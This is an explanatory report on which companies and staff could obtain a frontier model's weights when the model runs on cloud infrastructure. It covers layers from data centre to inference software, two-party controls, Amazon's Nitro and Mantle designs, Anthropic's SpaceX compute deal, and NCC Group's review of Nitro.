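# Who can reach a frontier model's weights when a third-party cloud serves it

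## What does it mean to be inside the boundary around a model's weights?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, and sell access to them in two main ways. Customers can use the developer's own service or a cloud platform (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Azure). This choice affects whose computers hold the model while it runs and whose staff maintain those computers, and therefore who could copy the model.

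A thief would want to copy the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs little more than hardware to run them on and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights.

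The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers towards safe deployment. They might also be able to run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

### Why the weights lie open while a model runs

A language model generates text by turning its input into numbers and repeatedly multiplying them by its weights, a process called inference. The multiplication uses the weights' actual values, so the weights have to be in plaintext, meaning unencrypted, where it happens. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of inference.

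In ordinary serving, a machine fetches the model file from storage, decrypts it, and moves the weights through its main memory into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips (often GPUs) that do the multiplying. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes weights that load once, when the service starts, and stay in accelerator memory for as long as it runs, possibly through millions of requests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) notes that the weights are also unencrypted in the machine's main memory and on the connections between chips, where anyone with enough privilege or physical access can read them.

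The usual advice, for example in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is to encrypt weights at rest and in transit, so that a thief who steals a disk or taps a network cable gets only scrambled data. But the serving machine must decrypt the file to answer requests, and after that the file's encryption doesn't protect the copy in the machine's memory. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consider perimeter defences insufficient for this reason, since weights "must be decrypted during use". Confidential computing, a family of hardware protections, is meant to address this by stopping a machine's owner from reading what runs on it, though Jain and colleagues write that most inference still runs without it.

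### The layers of a serving machine

Control of a low layer usually brings some control over everything above it, so it helps to start from the ground.

Whoever controls the **building** has physical access to the machine. An intruder there can attach equipment to the link between the main processor and the accelerator, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which an eavesdropper on that link recovered a neural network without loss. This is harder with a frontier model because of its size. Asad and Grunseid put the usable memory of one Nvidia B200 accelerator at 183 GB, so a terabyte of weights requires at least six, and a thief would have to capture data from several devices and piece it together.

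The next layer is the **hardware and its firmware**, the built-in software that runs before any operating system starts. Servers typically contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or update the machine remotely. Someone who controls it may be able to change what runs beneath all the other software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends putting the network that reaches these controllers in the most sensitive category and vetting firmware suppliers.

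The **hypervisor** divides a physical machine into virtual machines and controls their access to memory and devices. A cloud customer normally rents a virtual machine that runs on the cloud's hypervisor. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how clouds serve language models, lists cloud providers, hypervisor software and rogue administrators among those that can inspect raw memory and extract weights from it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, says typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, in contrast to its own Nitro hypervisor, which operators can reach only through a restricted interface.

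The virtual machine runs a guest operating system, whose administrator can normally read the memory of any program on it. If the developer rents the virtual machine, that administrator is probably one of the developer's engineers.

The **inference software** already has access to the weights because it must load them to run the model. A few added lines of code could copy them somewhere else. The software also relies on a lot of third-party code, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that flaws or tampering in outside libraries could expose the weights.

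A **deployment system** builds that software, chooses which version to run and starts it on the machines. Someone who controls it may never need to log in to a serving machine, because they can release a version that leaks the weights it receives through the normal process. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" and note that if the cloud builds the program, the developer cannot be sure that nobody added a function to reveal the weights.

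The **key management system** runs alongside this stack. It stores encryption keys and controls who or what may use them. Reading the weights then depends on having permission under a policy rather than knowing a key, so anyone who can edit the policy can grant themselves permission to decrypt, even if it currently forbids them. Where the key system belongs to the cloud provider, Pattern Labs and Anthropic hold that the provider "essentially has access to it", both physically and over the network. Decrypting the weights also requires the encrypted file, which is often stored in the same cloud.

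### Three parties, two things to rent

Pattern Labs and Anthropic sort the people around these layers into three parties. The model owner is usually the company that trained the model. The data owner is the customer, who sends prompts and receives answers. The service provider, typically a cloud company, supplies the computers. In their threat model, each party treats the other two as potential attackers to identify what it must take on trust. This assumption implies nothing about anyone's intentions.

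The provider can sell infrastructure as a service, renting out virtual machines, accelerators, storage and key management on which the model owner builds its own inference service. It can also sell inference as a service, a ready-made interface to models, for which the paper's examples are Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure's AI services.

According to Jain and colleagues, a developer that rents infrastructure keeps the software stack but gives up physical control of the hardware. If the developer also sells access directly, this is first-party serving, even if someone else owns every machine. With inference as a service, the cloud can control the software stack too, running the inference software on weights the developer has supplied. This arrangement is best called cloud-run serving. The developer may still run the inference when a customer buys a model through a cloud's console or marketplace,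 which makes it a developer-run cloud service.

### The test for being inside

The weight boundary is the line around every person, organisation and system that could obtain plaintext weights. The test for membership is this: **a party is inside if it could obtain plaintext weights using only access it controls.**

A party that can grant itself access to the weights is inside the boundary, even if it never does so. For example, a storage administrator who can download the encrypted file but has no way to get the key is outside, but would be inside if they could also edit the key policy. An attacker who would first have to find an unknown flaw is outside until the attack succeeds, and then has the same access as the victim. The ability to switch a machine off does not imply the ability to copy what is on it. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential computing, the platform operator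 can cut the power or block the network, but should not be able to see unencrypted weights.

The test concerns ability, which can differ from authorisation. A hypervisor administrator may be able to read a tenant's memory without having permission to do so. RAND recommends that authorised staff work with weights only through software that makes copying difficult, so a researcher could have permission to use the weights but no practical way to take a copy. RAND also sensibly recommends reducing the number of people with authorised access, but many other people could still be able to reach the weights.

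This distinction helps in weighing companies' assurances. OpenAI, describing security for its data centre partnerships with other countries, promises that nobody will gain access to its models "without our direct approval". That promise is about authorisation, separate from the technical measures listed around it. AWS makes a claim about ability in its Nitro documentation, writing that "there is no mechanism for any system or person to log in" to the host machines or read the memory of customers' virtual machines. If true, this protects against a dishonest employee much better than a rule would. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that it is also harder for an outsider to check, but add that a third party has reviewed Amazon's design. The claim covers operators using the system as built and doesn't address what the people who write and update Nitro could do together.

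### The smallest group that could take the weights

Some parties cannot pass the test alone but could together. For any arrangement, we can therefore count the fewest parties whose combined access would yield plaintext weights. That number is two if one company stores the encrypted file, another holds the key, and there is no other way to get the weights. It drops to one if the first company also controls the hypervisor of an ordinary serving machine, because that company can read the plaintext weights from memory without the key.

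The number of parties who must cooperate to reach the weights depends on whether we count people or companies. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), which sets out protections against the most capable states, requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on weights (dual authorisation). This raises the minimum from one employee to two for the operations it covers. It doesn't raise the minimum number of companies, since both people may work for the same employer. A party can also cooperate unknowingly. For example, an operator that installs a supplier's tampered update gives the supplier its own access to the weights.

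A simple calculation, purely illustrative, connects these counts to risk. Suppose that *k* parties can each take the weights alone, that each has a 1% chance of compromise in a given year, and that the compromises are independent. The chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^*k*

which is 1% for one party, about 2% for two and about 3.9% for four. Now suppose instead that an attacker must compromise two particular parties, because neither can act alone. The chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. Each extra party that can act alone adds nearly a full percentage point, while a requirement for a second party's help divides the risk by a hundred.

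The 1% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is often wrong. Two companies may use the same contractor, whose login works at both. They may also run the same software. Jain and colleagues cite the XZ Utils backdoor, in which one compromised package opened network access to otherwise isolated machines. Storage and key management may also be separate services under a single account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key policy and decrypts them.

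If each party's own risk is fixed, dependence between the parties lowers the chance that at least one is compromised and raises the chance that several are compromised together. In the extreme case, one event compromises every party, and each party's own risk stays at 1%. The chance that at least one of four parties is compromised is then 1%, so the earlier 3.9% was too high. But the chance that both of two required parties are compromised is also 1%, a hundred times the earlier figure. Shared staff, software or keys therefore most weaken arrangements that rely on an attacker needing to compromise several parties at once. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues require links between facilities to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers.

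### Weights and prompts have separate boundaries

The machines that hold the weights also process customers' prompts, and cloud companies talk about protecting prompts far more often than weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent protections, and a system can have either or both. In one design they describe, the customer's encrypted connection ends at the service provider, which reads the prompt and passes it into a sealed environment. The weights are inside that environment, where the provider cannot see them.

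A confidentiality promise can cover a customer's data without covering the model's weights. *Security Model*, from the AI developer Cohere, describes an encrypted service in which neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read a customer's plaintext prompts or responses. Its list of what outsiders cannot read does not include the weights. The same hardware might well protect them too, but the promise does not establish that.

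The meaning of "customer data" depends on who the customer is. When a developer rents virtual machines from Amazon, the developer is the customer, and the weights in those machines' memory are customer data under the Nitro assurance. If a bank buys inference from a model that the cloud runs, the bank is the customer. An assurance to the bank about customer data would most naturally cover its prompts and the answers it receives, since the weights belong to someone else.

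## Who is inside when the developer serves the model itself?

When someone uses Claude through Anthropic's own service, or a GPT model through OpenAI's, the developer runs the inference, but largely on machines that other companies own. The cloud company is no longer the seller, but it may still be able to reach the weights, because a machine's owner may be able to read its memory.

### Whose machines run Claude and GPT

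OpenAI publishes a list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle its customers' data. As of July 9, 2026, the list included six cloud infrastructure suppliers for OpenAI's API and the business versions of ChatGPT: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI listed Microsoft in 23 countries and Amazon only in the United States.

From 2019 to 2023, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required all training and inference to run on Azure, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. Demand outgrew that arrangement, and OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because it had run out of GPUs. It reached a cloud deal with Google, a rival developer, that May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025).

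Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across these suppliers and across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Any machines the software uses to run inference for a model must have a copy of the model's weights. Anthropic could keep its most valuable models off some suppliers' machines, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to publish which models run where.

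Subprocessor lists are imperfect evidence of who can reach a model's weights. They concern customer data, and a company listed under "cloud infrastructure" might store files without running a model. They can also be incomplete. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives changes to companies' policies, has a copy of Anthropic's list from July 21, 2026. It lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft as cloud infrastructure for all products but doesn't include SpaceX, although Anthropic had announced its deal with SpaceX more than two months earlier.

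A supplier comes inside the boundary when the weights reach its machines, not when it signs a contract. Most of the spending in Anthropic's prospectus is for future capacity, and Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warns investors that contracted capacity may not yet have power and permits.

### Claude in a rival's data centre

SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its xAI business, which makes the Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). xAI said that the site has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and that the capacity would serve subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that Claude inference would begin ramping up there "in the next few days", Upstox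 reported. Ordinary inference there puts plaintext Claude weights in the memory of GPUs that SpaceX owns.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. The agreements turned out to cover both sites. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or roughly $45 billion over three years, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. By October, further deals had brought the possible total to $120.5 billion, according to Forlini.

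A rival could do more with stolen weights than most thieves could, since it already has the hardware to run them and the staff to study them. But stealing them would put more than a billion dollars of monthly revenue at risk. These incentives affect how likely a theft is, but not who could carry one out.

The same conflict of interest exists at Anthropic's other hosts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products, but they have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first or "gain insight" into how Anthropic's business runs. That warning is about commercial information and scarce capacity, so it isn't an admission that the suppliers can copy Claude.

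It is unclear what protects the weights at Colossus. *Anthropic Gives Your Data to Elon Musk*, a hostile post about the deal on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that neither company's announcement mentioned data isolation, customer-held keys or protection against the operator. A press release is a poor source of security details, and Anthropic may have negotiated strong protections. But Amazon has publicly claimed that its staff cannot read its tenants' memory. Without a comparable claim for Colossus, the sensible default is to count SpaceX as inside.

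### What the developer controls as a tenant

A developer that rents virtual machines has considerable control over them, but all of that control depends on layers that the host runs.

| Layer | What the developer controls | What the host controls |
|---|---|---|
| Account and access rules | Which staff and programs may open files, start machines or use keys | The system that enforces those rules |
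| Virtual machine | The operating system image and its administrators | The hypervisor beneath it |
| Inference software | The code, its review and its release | The machines that run it |
| Encryption keys | The policy on who may use them | Often, the service that stores them |
| Hardware | Which type of machine to rent | Firmware, repairs and physical access |

If the host runs the key management system, the host's software determines whether a server meets the developer's key policy. The developer can keep its keys elsewhere, which would stop the host's storage and key staff from decrypting the weights file, but the weights would still end up in plaintext on the host's machine.

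An Anthropic job advert describes a team that validates inference servers, and the systems that distribute traffic among them, on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Such a team can catch a faulty or altered release, but it has no obvious way to notice that someone has changed the servers' firmware unless the hardware can prove what it has loaded.

Some providers rent out whole machines with no hypervisor of their own, so the tenant controls that layer, but the host still controls the firmware and the building. The choice of chip also affects how many companies are involved. Amazon designs Trainium and Google designs TPUs, so on those chips the host is also the chip designer. On an Nvidia GPU, the developer also has to trust Nvidia, which supplies the GPU's firmware.

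Anthropic is now trying to depend less on its competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini describes it as essentially setting up its own data centres, but outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. If Anthropic takes over the firmware and hypervisor at these sites, the partners' staff would have only physical access, and stealing a very large model that way is much harder. If the partners run those layers too, Anthropic will mostly have replaced its current hosts with new ones.

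### Controls on the developer's own staff

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of how it restricts access to weights, though OpenAI's controls may differ. In October 2024 Anthropic set out non-binding plans to end standing high-privilege access to weights, give researchers tools that work without direct access, require several people to authorise access, and plant fake weights to catch intruders. It had put some of these plans into practice by May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

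The central measure is two-party control. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. One dishonest employee, or a hacker with one employee's login, therefore can't get the weights by the approved route without deceiving or recruiting somebody else. The permission expires automatically, which also prevents old permissions from piling up.

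Requiring a second person's approval does little against the cloud operator. A host that reads a virtual machine's memory from outside the machine never sends a request to Anthropic's approval system, so the second person has no chance to refuse it.

Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code and cryptographic signatures on every change. These controls make it harder for one engineer to slip weight-copying code into the inference software. The signatures could also reveal that a host had swapped in different software, but only if something outside the host's control checks them before the weights are released.

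Limits on outbound bandwidth are a more unusual idea, which Anthropic called experimental. They slow theft because the weights are so large. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to leave a data centre at one gigabit per second, and about three months at one megabit per second. (These speeds are illustrative, not Anthropic's settings.) A low enough limit gives the security team time to notice a theft even after an attacker has taken over much of the system. In 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected them to become that tight only over time.

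Whether such a limit would also restrict the host depends on where it is applied. If it is a setting on the developer's virtual network, the host could send the data another way, because it controls the physical network underneath. A limit on the building's outside connections could slow a remote attacker who had taken over the host's systems, but it wouldn't stop a technician from carrying out a storage drive.

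Monitoring has the same weakness. Anthropic logs access to weights and raises automatic alerts, which should record an employee opening a model file but would not record the hypervisor reading the weights from memory. The fake weights might work better against a curious storage administrator at the cloud company, if Anthropic can see a record of the attempt to open them.

So these controls mainly reduce the number of Anthropic employees who could take the weights on their own. Only one measure in the 2025 report is aimed directly at other companies. It requires third-party partners to adopt equivalent controls, including protections against insiders and approval for access to deployed models. That could restrain individual cloud employees, but the cloud company itself would run the controls.

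In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from "sophisticated insiders". Its definition covers anyone, including its own staff, who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Two-party control still hinders these insiders, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop them.

These measures may have changed since the May 2025 report, which still appears to be the fullest public description of them. Anthropic rewrote the underlying policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by late May. It mentions no loosening of the weight controls in its public summaries of the revisions, which is weak evidence that the controls remain in force.

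### When the developer owns the cloud

Google trains Gemini and serves it from its own data centres. Amazon trains the Nova models and sells them through Bedrock, its cloud service. In both cases the developer and the cloud operator are one company, so no separate host could take the weights, though hardware suppliers and any outside landlords might still be able to.

Serving the model itself can considerably reduce the number of companies that can reach the weights. With the invented 1% yearly chance of compromise per company used earlier, the risk would be 1% for one company acting as both developer and host, about 4.9% for Anthropic and four hosts, and about 6.8% for OpenAI and six hosts. These figures assume that every host runs inference and can read its machines' memory, so that any one company could take the weights alone. They also assume that a company doing both jobs is no easier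 to break into than a company doing one, which is doubtful because it has more staff and more systems to attack.

The number of people inside may not fall. Google still needs hypervisor engineers, data centre technicians and people who deploy models. But because it employs them, it can vet them, inspect their access and require the host team and the model team to approve sensitive changes together, whereas Anthropic has to negotiate with Amazon or SpaceX for anything similar. The drawback is that the same management oversees every team, so no outside company could refuse an improper order from the top.

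A flaw in shared infrastructure could also affect several competing developers at once. Google and Amazon each supply both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Google runs Gemini on the same host software that it rents to customers, one serious flaw in that software could expose models from three developers. Running Gemini on separate systems would reduce that risk.

### Claude Platform on AWS

Anthropic, the model's developer, runs Claude Platform on AWS, a cloud service launched in May 2026 that customers reach through their Amazon accounts. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the service's inference software, whereas AWS operates Bedrock's.

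A customer signs each request with AWS credentials or an AWS-issued key. An AWS gateway checks the customer's permissions, obtains a signed token confirming their identity, and forwards the request with the token to Anthropic, whose software runs the model. AWS also bills the customer and can log the request. AWS doesn't need the weights for any of this, so it would be outside the boundary for this service if it did nothing else.

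When AWS (2026) announced the service, it said customer data was processed "outside the AWS security boundary". By November 2026, however, Anthropic's documentation stated that it runs inference on AWS infrastructure, and that only customer workspaces created before September 18 might run elsewhere. AWS therefore now normally owns the hardware that holds the weights, as well as handling sign-in and billing.

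AWS also says in its FAQ that Anthropic processes the data "outside the AWS boundary". The data could still be processed on Amazon hardware if the boundary refers to the systems AWS takes responsibility for rather than its buildings. A customer would probably be wrong to conclude from the phrase that Amazon has no physical control over the model. Likewise, Anthropic's phrase "Anthropic-managed infrastructure" specifies who manages the machines but not who owns them.

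AWS has much the same access to the weights here as when it rents machines to Anthropic for Claude's ordinary API. Its staff don't deploy the inference software, so they can't simply release a version that leaks the weights, but the company still controls the layers below that software. The platform's pool of capacity is separate from both the ordinary API and Bedrock, so more machines hold copies of the weights, but no additional company is involved. Customers can attach their own encryption key from Amazon's key service, but that key belongs to the customer's workspace and doesn't affect who can read the model's weights.

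## Who can reach the weights on Amazon Bedrock?

On Amazon Bedrock, the developer supplies a model and Amazon runs it with its own inference software in an account it owns. Amazon therefore controls every layer from the building to the inference program, whereas it controls only the layers below Anthropic's software when Anthropic rents its machines for Anthropic's own service. This control puts Amazon inside the weight boundary on Bedrock. Amazon's security measures determine how many of its employees are also inside the boundary, and how many of those employees would have to work together to take a copy of the weights.

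### The accounts a model passes through

In Bedrock's older design, each developer uploaded its models to what Amazon called an escrow account, according to documentation from the time quoted in an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer forum. A separate Bedrock account had permission to call the models, and developers could not see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. An escrow agent is normally a neutral third party, but here Amazon was the escrow agent and also ran the inference.

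AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes a "model deployment account" for each developer, which the developer cannot access. According to AWS Community, a site for AWS users, the Bedrock team owns and operates the account in which models run, whether customers share computing capacity or one customer reserves its own. It is unclear how these accounts relate to the escrow accounts, since a developer needs at least write permission to upload a file. Perhaps developers deliver a model to one account and Amazon copies it to another.

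Poolside, which develops coding models, says its models are encrypted at rest in a Bedrock deployment account. Amazon doesn't appear to have published who controls the keys for developers' original models. For models that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), AWS says the customer can use its own key and cut off Bedrock's access by editing the key policy. Developers may have privately negotiated similar control over their original models.

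The table follows the weights through the process. Mantle is Bedrock's current inference engine, the system that loads models and runs them.

| Step | Whose account | Who or what acts | Apparently unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | An escrow account for the developer (older design) | The developer's staff | Whether the current design keeps this account |
| Storage | Amazon's deployment account for that developer | The Bedrock team's systems | Whose key encrypts the file, and who can edit the key's policy |
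| Loading | Amazon's | The parts of Mantle that handle weights | Whether a machine must prove what software it runs to get the key |
| Inference | Amazon's | Mantle's inference software | Whether the developer can inspect that software |
| Software updates | Amazon's | Amazon's deployment system | Who approves and signs each version |

Amazon also needs copies in several places. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions, or groups of data centres, from which customers can call Claude on one of Bedrock's endpoints. In seven of them, spread across the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Japan and Australia, customers can have requests processed in that region alone, so each must hold the weights of at least one Claude model. More sites mean more technicians with physical access, though AWS grants entry only to specified areas for a limited time and requires staff to wipe or destroy storage media before it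 leaves a data centre.

### Slack's escrow arrangement

Slack, the workplace messaging company, used a form of escrow before it moved to Bedrock. It wanted to run a leading language model without sending customers' messages to the model's developer. But most developers keep their models secret and, as Slack put it in 2024, "don't like to hand them to customers to deploy on their own hardware".

Slack used Amazon SageMaker, a service for hosting machine learning models, with AWS as the "trusted broker" between Slack and the model's developer. The model ran in an escrow VPC (virtual private cloud), a closed-off network within AWS. Slack's systems reached the model through permissions that work across separate AWS accounts, according to InfoQ (2026). Slack wrote in 2026 that the developer had no access to its customers' data and that the weights "remained inaccessible to us".

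Slack called this a "zero-knowledge environment", but the term applies only between Slack and the developer. Slack could keep its messages from the developer, and the developer could keep its weights from Slack, because both trusted AWS, whose machines held the messages and weights together.

Slack eventually moved to a combination of Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, mostly for practical reasons, including GPU shortages, regional outages and the work of forecasting how many machines it would need.

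### How Nitro keeps Amazon's host staff out

Bedrock's serving machines run on the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath Amazon's rented virtual machines. A conventional hypervisor works alongside a privileged control system, called Dom0 in Xen and the parent partition in Microsoft's Hyper-V, which manages devices such as disks and network cards. Administrators can log in to this control system and use its privileges.

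Nitro splits up the control system, according to AWS, moving storage, networking and management from the main processor to separate processors called Nitro Cards. The small hypervisor that remains divides up memory and processor time. It has no shell (the command line an administrator would normally use) or other interactive access, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). A security chip protects the firmware from unauthorised changes.

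AWS says that because its engineers can use only a restricted maintenance interface, they cannot examine subtle faults on production machines and may have to work with the customer to reproduce them on special debugging hardware. This inconvenience makes the claim of restricted access more believable, because a company with easier access would probably use it.

AWS (2024) says Nitro's protection extends to accelerators, and that no AWS employee has any way to access the data customers send to them. The claim covers Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU machine.

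Protection against physical attack varies more between machines. AWS says newer processors always encrypt the machine's main memory, which makes it harder to read weights from a stolen memory module. In 2024 AWS described encrypted links between accelerators as a feature of two upcoming products, its Trainium2 chip and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Someone able to attach equipment to a machine might find an older one easier to attack.

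Nitro protects a virtual machine from the staff who run the host, but not from the virtual machine's owner. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* therefore advises customers with very sensitive data to build a machine image that their own administrators cannot log in to. On Bedrock, the owner is Amazon's Bedrock team, so with Nitro alone, one of that team's administrators could log in to a serving machine and read the weights.

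### What Mantle adds

Amazon announced Mantle in December 2025. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* contrasts it with Bedrock's baseline, which let employees get temporary access to the systems they needed for a task. AWS logged and audited any access to systems that process customer data. This baseline limited how many people had access at any moment, but some employees could evidently still get it.

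Amazon says it has removed the means of logging in to Mantle. It does not install Secure Shell (the standard remote login tool), Session Manager (Amazon's own equivalent) or a serial console (a basic text connection that administrators can use when a machine's network fails). Amazon maintains the system through automation and restricted commands. Mantle also accepts updates to its inference software only after checking their cryptographic signatures, so an employee can't simply install a modified program.

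NitroTPM, a virtual version of the security chip found in many computers, provides a further check on the parts of Mantle that handle weights and run inference. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software a machine loads as it starts, then signs the record. Another system can compare this record with the fingerprints of approved software, which is a form of attestation. If someone had altered the software, its fingerprint would no longer match.

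Attestation protects the weights best when the key that decrypts them is released only after attestation succeeds. AWS customers can set up the key management system to release a key only to a machine with the right fingerprint. If Bedrock does this for weights, an employee who started an altered machine couldn't decrypt them. AWS doesn't say in its post whether Bedrock does this, who keeps the list of approved fingerprints, or whether developers can check them. If Amazon keeps the list, attestation can stop a dishonest employee from swapping the software, but it can't stop Amazon from approving a new program and adding that program's fingerprint.

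### Does the promise cover weights?

AWS says Mantle's design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". Its examples of customer data are prompts and the model's responses, and do not include the developer's weights.

Amazon has said elsewhere that weights deserve the same protection. In its 2024 post, it wrote that the operator of AI infrastructure must not be able to access "AI data", and gave weights as an example. But it was describing Nitro to customers who run models on rented machines, more than a year before it announced Mantle. In his 2026 slides, Wilson, an Amazon vice-president, also listed keeping weights from operators as a requirement for AI inference. These statements make it likely that Amazon designed Mantle with weights in mind, but they are not a public commitment to Bedrock's developers.

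The gap in the wording probably makes little practical difference while a model is answering requests, because the weights and prompts are on the same machines and removing remote login protects both.

Outside those machines, protecting weights is a different problem from protecting prompts. Customers send prompts to Mantle over an encrypted connection. The weights arrive before any customer uses the model, remain in storage, and presumably pass through test machines while Amazon's engineers get the model working on the company's hardware. An employee who could read the stored file and use its key, or log in to a test machine, could copy the model without accessing Mantle.

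AWS's key management service has its own zero operator access design, so its staff should be unable to extract keys. But anyone who can edit a key's policy can still authorise decryption, and the Bedrock team may well be able to edit the policies for keys that protect weights on Bedrock.

Amazon's standard contract is similarly unclear about weights on Bedrock. In 2023, Amazon added a term stating that AWS staff have no access to "Your Content" on Nitro machines and no technical means to copy it (AWS, 2023). That term fits a developer who rents a virtual machine and loads weights onto it. On Bedrock, Amazon owns the account and the machines, so it is less clear that the weights count as the developer's content. AWS's May 2026 terms define "Your Content" to include "Company Content" and "Customer Content", which does not settle the question. Private agreements between Amazon and the developers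 may well settle it.

### Who can change the software

Amazon's signature on a program shows that it passed through Amazon's release process, not that it is harmless, so the protection depends on who can get code through that process.

According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, at least one other team member or stakeholder must review every change, as must an experienced engineer from a special review programme. Significant changes also need a security review. After automated checks, an automated pipeline builds and signs the software. Only the pipeline can use the signing key, and it logs each use. Amazon installs new versions in stages, so it can stop if something goes wrong.

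At least three people, including the author, should therefore see each change. A dishonest engineer would have to recruit both reviewers or hide the harmful code well enough to fool them. The people who maintain the pipeline might have another way to get harmful code in, although their changes to the pipeline should also go through review.

Amazon has published much less about Mantle's own inference software. It says that updates need a signature, but not who approves them or how many reviewers they need. This approval process is probably the more important one for protecting the weights, because a tampered version of the software could send the weights elsewhere. Mantle's restricted environment might block such a transfer, but Amazon controls that environment as well.

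AWS claims more generally that "no individual or group could subvert important security controls", because separate teams run the systems that grant access and the systems that monitor it. That should make it difficult for a few employees to conspire, but the teams all report to Amazon's management, which could order changes to both systems. AWS also says its zero operator access services protect data against "coerced disclosure". Staff who can't reach the data can't hand it over, but a government or criminal able to coerce the company could demand new software that makes the data reachable.

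Amazon has already made exceptions to Mantle's promise of zero operator access when it comes to prompts. It stores some traffic to certain models for abuse detection, and its staff may review flagged conversations with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon disclosed these exceptions, and they don't expose weights, but they show that zero operator access is a design choice Amazon can revise.

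Anthropic and OpenAI can approve or reject releases of the inference software they run on rented machines, but they don't appear to have that power over Mantle's releases.

### What NCC Group checked

Most of the outside evidence for Amazon's claims comes from one review of Nitro by the cybersecurity firm NCC Group. Amazon commissioned the review in late 2022, and NCC did the work in early 2023 and published its report that May (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The reviewers asked whether Nitro's design supported seven claims Amazon makes about it.

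According to four of the claims, employees cannot log in to the host machines, use administrative commands to see customers' content, read content in a virtual machine's storage or on encrypted disks, or read encrypted network traffic. Two more are that administrative commands always require authorisation and always leave a log entry. The remaining claim is that the hosts run only tested and signed software, and that no employee can install code on them directly.

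NCC concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report, Redford and Kuan (2023) found no alternative way in and no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. They also noted limits on how many machines a misused login could affect. They judged that the development process gave even a malicious administrator or Nitro engineer no opportunity to slip in unauthorised functions. This is evidence that the system is protected against a lone insider, but it doesn't cover a change that Amazon itself authorises.

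The reviewers interviewed senior Nitro engineers, watched screen-sharing sessions and read design documents, including internal ones that they could view only on an Amazon system. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how Amazon had built particular components. Redford and Kuan warn that they cannot guarantee that what Amazon told them was accurate or that the finished system matches its design.

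They also excluded some of the layers that matter most for weights:

- the hypervisor
- the Nitro Cards, with their firmware and software
- Amazon's wider systems for controlling virtual machines
- the physical environment and its security

The review supports the claim that Amazon's administrators have no ordinary way to log in or read customers' data. It gives little evidence about flaws in the hypervisor or about what a technician could do with physical access.

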